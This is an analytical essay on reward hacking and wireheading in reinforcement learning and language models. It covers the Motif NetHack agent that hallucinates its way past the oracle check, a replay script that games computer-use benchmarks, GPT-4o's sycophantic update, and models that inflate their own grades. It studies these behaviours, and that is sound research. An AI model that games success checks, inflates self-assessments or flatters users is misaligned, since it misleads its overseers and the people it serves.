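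They built DigiWorld to meet all five. It has 15 purpose-built Android apps, including a bank, a music player and a flight-booking service. Its tasks come from 387 templates, such as sending a certain amount of money to a certain person. Each app has about ten sets of data, ten visual themes and ten starting states. Combined with different amounts, names and other details, these give more than 3.2 million configurations.

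Some of the many combinations would be impossible or already solved, so software removes these in advance. For instance, it rejects a payment larger than the account balance. It also runs the success check before the agent starts and discards any configuration that already passes. After an attempt, the test compares the app's database with its earlier state to check whether, say, the payment went through.

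The replay script's remaining successes on DigiWorld came from simple tasks such as logging out, where the right button is always in the same place. The script failed almost completely on tasks that depend on the data, such as searching or filtering.

The variation also exposed weaknesses in the models. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate varied by 16 percentage points on average between configurations that differed only in visual theme. Part of that difference is chance, because the model does not act the same way every time, but a benchmark with a single theme could not reveal the problem.

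Varying the tasks makes it harder to say how precise a score is. Researchers often report a 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true score 95% of the time. In a simulation based on DigiWorld's results, intervals that allowed only for differences between repeated attempts contained the true score 17% of the time. Also allowing for differences between configurations raised this to 56%, and adding differences between task templates raised it to 95%. When the researchers allowed for all three kinds of difference, the intervals for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro on DigiWorld overlapped too much to show which model was better.

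### How the replay script differs from the NetHack agent

The paper does not cite Motif, and a replay script is not an example of wireheading. The script does not alter the measurement, and when it succeeds, it completes the task by saving the file or sending the message. But it would be wrong to conclude from its score that it can use a computer. The NetHack agent, by contrast, had learned real skills, such as surviving and recognising a yellow mold, but had not found the oracle.

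The two flaws therefore need different remedies, and a good test must both vary the starting conditions and check what really happened. NetHack's dungeon changes with every game, so a recording of one successful game would be useless in the next. The changing dungeons didn't stop the hallucinating agent, whose trick works in any dungeon with a yellow mold and another monster. Checking the game's internal state would have stopped it, but OSWorld and MobileWorld already make that kind of check, and the replay script still beat or matched the models on both.

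Even a test that does both can have flaws nobody has thought of. An article on D'Oro's 2026 talk, AI Engineer's *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), notes that DigiWorld's defence works against replay but not necessarily against other ways of gaming a benchmark. Designers therefore also need to watch what successful agents do. The NetHack agent's 30% success rate seemed believable for a hard task, and the researchers discovered the trick only because they were curious about how the agent was winning.

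## What misalignment by composition claims and how well it holds

Klissarov and colleagues define misalignment by composition as misaligned behaviour that emerges when an agent optimises a combination of rewards, each of which leads to aligned behaviour when optimised alone. Their example is the oracle task. D'Oro counts both agents trained on a single reward as aligned, because the one trained on the task reward was merely incompetent and the one trained on Motif's intrinsic reward played carefully, much as a person would. Only the agent trained on the sum of the two rewards learned to hallucinate the oracle.

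D'Oro's explanation is that the language model's reward taught the agent to fight, eat and survive for thousands of steps, and these skills gave it more ways to exploit the task reward. He writes that two rewards that give good results separately can give a bad result when added together if one of them makes the agent more capable.

The argument relies on a loose use of "aligned", since an agent that never finds the oracle has not done what the designers wanted, however well it plays. In TalkRL's *Pierluca D'Oro and Martin Klissarov on Motif and RLAIF*, a 2023 podcast interview, D'Oro said that the task-only agent's behaviour was not good, but one could still call it aligned because it did nothing surprising. By "aligned" he seems to mean free of unwanted tricks rather than successful.

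### Whether the combination was at fault

In an invented example, an agent can follow only three policies. It can explore the first few levels, descend to look for the oracle, or wait for a yellow mold and hallucinate. Passing the test is worth 50 points.

| Policy | Intrinsic reward | Success rate | Expected task reward | Total at task weight 1 | Total at task weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
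| Explore | 100 | 0% | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Descend | 90 | 10% | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Hallucinate | 80 | 30% | 15 | 95 | 110 |

If the task reward has weight w, exploring earns 100 and hallucinating earns 80 + 15w, so hallucinating earns the most once w exceeds 4/3. Descending earns 90 + 5w and is never the best choice. An agent trained on the intrinsic reward alone therefore explores, but adding enough task reward makes it cheat by hallucinating.

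But hallucinating is also the best of the three policies under the task reward alone, earning 15 while the other two earn 5 and 0. An agent able to carry out all three would therefore cheat even without an intrinsic reward. The success check was already flawed, and combining the intrinsic and task rewards made that flaw reachable.

The NetHack results fit this reading. Motif's agents succeeded less often on the version of the task that ruled out hallucination, so for players of their ability the trick was probably the more reliable way to pass. The weights point the same way. The reward for passing the test dwarfed the intrinsic reward, so the best policy for the sum was probably close to the best policy for the task reward. (An expert who could nearly always reach the real oracle might have no use for the trick.)

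Combining rewards can also create a fault that neither reward has alone. Suppose instead that descending earns 70 in intrinsic reward and succeeds 30% of the time, while hallucinating earns 95 and succeeds 20% of the time. Exploring now earns the most intrinsic reward, and descending earns the most task reward. But for any task weight between 1/2 and 5, hallucinating earns the most combined reward, even though it comes second on each reward alone. This would be misalignment by composition in the full sense, but nothing in the NetHack results suggests that it happened there.

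D'Oro can still reasonably reply that designers can only inspect the agents they manage to train, not the best possible policy for a reward. They may therefore miss a flaw in the reward until they train an agent strong enough to find it. The agent trained on the task reward alone learned nothing, so it gave no sign that the success check was faulty.

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, define misalignment in a way that supports D'Oro. They compare the agent's utility function, a score for each possible course of events, with its designers' true one, and average the difference over what the agent actually does. Leaving aside a rescaling step, an agent that never triggers the oracle check has no misalignment on this measure, because it gets no reward and deserves none, while a skilled agent with the same check can be highly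 misaligned.

Ability has the same effect in small simulations. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) tested planning agents in grids of up to 20 by 20 squares, where stepping on a certain tile corrupted the agent's reward or its observations. Agents with little computing power sometimes missed this chance to wirehead, but those that could plan far enough ahead took it consistently.

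D'Oro's argument is therefore strongest as a warning about testing. If designers have checked a reward only with a weak agent, they need to check it again after any change that makes the agent stronger. Adding a second reward can make an agent stronger, but so can longer training or a better algorithm. To test whether combining the rewards matters in itself, one could train an agent on Motif's reward first and then on the task reward alone. If it learned to hallucinate, the skills gained from Motif's reward would be enough to explain the behaviour, without the agent having to optimise both rewards at once.

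### Whether the agent was wireheading

In the paper, Klissarov and colleagues describe the agent as hacking the reward function. In his post, D'Oro uses the more specific word "wireheading", on the grounds that the agent operated directly on its own sensory system. One could object that the agent ate a corpse, which the rules of NetHack allow, and never touched the code that computes the reward.

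The word "wireheading" comes from a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centre of their own brains. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls a thought experiment by Ring and Orseau a precise analogy. In it, an agent can use a "delusion box" to change what it observes and so increase its reward. The yellow mold works much like a delusion box, although the agent can't choose which delusion it gets.

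Most published definitions cover a case like this. Majha and colleagues define wireheading as corrupting the agent's internal structure to get maximal reward without achieving the designer's goal. They include corrupting observations when the reward depends on them. In their work, one tile made the agent see rewards all around it wherever it went. They distinguish this from specification gaming, in which an agent exploits a badly designed reward without corrupting its internal structure. Their example is a boat in a racing game that circles one spot to collect points and never finishes the race.

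Stuart Armstrong, in *Defining AI wireheading*, asks instead whether the agent has taken over a "narrow measurement channel", much smaller than the thing it is supposed to measure. An AI with the task of raising air pressure is wireheading if it builds small domes around the world's barometers and pumps air into them. If it fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, it has misunderstood the goal, but it has actually raised the pressure. The NetHack agent resembles the AI with the domes, because it changed how one neighbouring square looked instead of travelling at least four levels.

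Everitt and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use a more exact term, tampering with the input of the reward function, and treat it as one way of gaming a badly specified reward. This fits the oracle task well, because the check worked exactly as its programmers had written it and the agent gave it misleading input.

Under a stricter definition, it is less clear that the agent was wireheading. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, call an action task-focused if it affects the agent's observations only by changing the state of the world. Wireheading requires an action that affects the observations in some other way. Eating the mold changes the character's condition, which the game records just as it records hunger. The agent was wireheading if that condition is part of its sensor, but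 not if it is part of the state of the world. Majha and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to choose where to draw this line.

D'Oro's use of the word "wireheading" is reasonable, because the designers wanted to know which character was standing beside the agent, and the hallucination changed only how the agent saw that character. But the agent learned by trial and error that certain actions led to reward, and the word shouldn't suggest that it understood how its reward worked and decided to seize control of it.

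Whether a failure is called reward hacking or wireheading can affect the remedy. Africa and Ting argue that ordinary reward hacking calls for a better description of the goal, while wireheading calls for a system in which the agent can't control its reward signal. For the oracle task, both diagnoses lead to the same repair of looking up the neighbouring character in the game's own records.

### How far designers could have predicted it

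D'Oro also warned that engineers may hardly be able to predict whether a system like Motif will produce an aligned agent. His evidence is an experiment that reworded the prompt but kept the same pairs of messages. The default prompt asked Llama 2 which of two "descriptions" was better. The new one called them "messages", asked the model to comment on its uncertainty, and told it to choose the one more likely to show improvement towards the goal.

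The researchers trained an agent on the oracle task with the new intrinsic reward and the task reward combined. It learned to go down the dungeon and look for the oracle instead of hallucinating. On the score task, the two prompts led to similar scores, with or without the task reward added to the intrinsic reward. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that performance is less sensitive to the prompt when many kinds of behaviour can succeed. This is plausible, but agents with similar scores may still have played differently.

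Small changes in a reward can change which policy is best. In the table above, at a task weight of 1.5, hallucinating earns 102.5, exploring 100 and descending 97.5. If a new prompt raised the intrinsic reward for descending from 90 to 96, descending would earn 103.5 and become the best policy. In Motif, however, the task reward was so large that a slight change in the intrinsic reward probably could not change the ranking. More likely, the new prompt led the agent to find a different way of earning the task reward first, and training then reinforced it.

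If so, luck may have played a part as well. An agent that happens to eat a yellow mold early in training may settle on hallucinating, while another with the same reward may find the stairs first. The paper does not give the number of training runs for the rewording experiment, which strongly affects how likely the result is to be chance. If the prompt had no effect and each run had an even chance of ending in either strategy, then with one run per prompt, the two prompts would appear to differ half the time. With five runs per prompt, a perfect split between them would happen by chance once in 512 experiments.

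Agents trained with the largest Llama 2 passed the oracle task most consistently. Agents trained with larger models also did better at reaching the third level, for which no trick is known, so the larger models' rewards probably taught more useful skills. If D'Oro's argument is right, agents with more skills will exploit a faulty check more often. Confirming this would require watching the agents trained with each model.

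On one task, a harmless-looking change in the prompt's wording coincided with a switch from cheating to honest play. Because only one task and one pair of prompts were compared, it is unclear how often this happens or whether some kinds of wording are safer than others. The result also shows that combining the two kinds of reward does not always produce misalignment, even on a task with a known flaw.

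### Whether chat models have the same problem

D'Oro suspected that misalignment by composition might appear even more with more powerful agents in open-ended settings. His example was chat models, which developers often train on several, possibly conflicting, rewards. He repeated the suggestion in the TalkRL interview, but neither time did he support it with experiments on chat models. Despite this concern, he later developed a method with Matthews and colleagues that deliberately combines rewards.

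The closest parallel in a widely used product is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in April 2025 and began withdrawing within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined changes that had "looked beneficial individually". One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

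This resembles D'Oro's warning, but the cause is different. In NetHack, the extra reward gave the agent new skills, whereas in GPT-4o it weakened a restraint. The ratings may also have been a bad reward on their own, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI had also changed the model's training data and its use of memory, and it described its explanation as an early assessment.

OpenAI missed the problem in a way that is closer to the NetHack case, where the oracle agent's good figures concealed behaviour that people could notice by looking. OpenAI's standard evaluations and a small user trial looked good, and it had no test for sycophancy before release. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the positive results.

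*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a more direct case of combined rewards, in which a language-model agent was trained on a weighted sum of five. One rewarded correct answers, and the others rewarded good working habits: grounding answers in evidence, keeping costs down, avoiding redundant steps and taking valid actions. Around step 1,302 of training, the scores for good habits were still rising, but accuracy had begun to fall.

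This happens because a sum rewards each component separately. Suppose all five components have a weight of one fifth and scores between 0 and 1. A model that loses 0.2 on correctness but gains 0.1 on each of the other four increases its total reward by 0.04. This is a failure of the combined reward, but it does not quite meet D'Oro's definition, because some of the components would be poor rewards on their own. For example, a model rewarded only for keeping costs down could score well by doing almost nothing.

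Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, studied rewards that pay for steps towards a goal as well as for the goal itself. Motif's reward does this when it pays the agent for opening a door. Marklund and colleagues describe such a reward, up to a change of scale and a constant, as

(1 − β)r + βV,

where r is the true reward, V is the value of a state, meaning how much reward a perfect agent could expect from there on compared with its average, and β is the degree of mixing.

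Their example has a waiting state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1 and a goal worth a large amount M. An agent that tries to leave the waiting state succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. From the stepping stone, it can stay or move on to the goal, which sends it back to the waiting state. If M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on needs 102 steps per round on average and earns 99 per round, or about 0.97 per step.

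Now suppose the designers mistakenly give a reward of 5 for being on the stepping stone. Moving on earns the agent 105 per round, or about 1.03 per step, but staying earns it 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues proved that any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, has this effect in their example if M is large enough and ε small enough.

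They also proved that a standard method of learning rewards from preferences can cause the problem when people choose according to what they expect to happen next. Llama 2 judged NetHack messages in much the same way. In the interview, Klissarov presented this as a strength of Motif, because a reward that resembles long-term value guides an agent well. Both views can be right, since such a reward speeds up learning but becomes dangerous when the agent can collect it repeatedly. Motif limits that danger by reducing the reward each time a message reappears.

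The result supports D'Oro's point that adding a helpful-looking reward to a correct one can ruin an agent's behaviour. But the agent in this example gets stuck on a means to the goal, whereas the NetHack agent faked the goal. The agent also shows the same bad behaviour when it optimises the value-based reward alone, so this case does not meet D'Oro's definition either. The proof covers only the three-state example, although Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures in more complex environments.

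Language models can also wirehead without any combination of rewards. Africa and Ting had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, do simple tasks and then grade their own answers. When the grade served as the reward, Llama's reward for summarising news articles rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. When the reward came from an outside measure of quality, Llama's accuracy reached about 0.20. When the models' grades did not affect their reward, they were still overconfident, but less so. Mistral learned to do arithmetic with an accuracy of 0.75 but still inflated its grades.

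Africa and Ting also proved that if an agent can manipulate its reward in every state and get the maximum of 1, while honest work earns at most some lower amount q, manipulation is better by at least 1 − q. A model that grades itself can manipulate its reward from the start because it only has to write down a high number, whereas the NetHack agent first had to learn how to hallucinate.

This difference weakens the analogy with chat models. The NetHack agent began with no skills, so a second reward could turn a harmless failure into a successful cheat. A chat model already has many skills before reinforcement learning, and may be able to exploit a faulty reward without a second one. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which tested such agents in simple grid environments, attributes reward hacking to combining imperfect objectives with capable models, and reports that reinforcement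 learning did not correct it. Developers of chat models therefore have good reason to worry about each reward separately, as well as about their combination.
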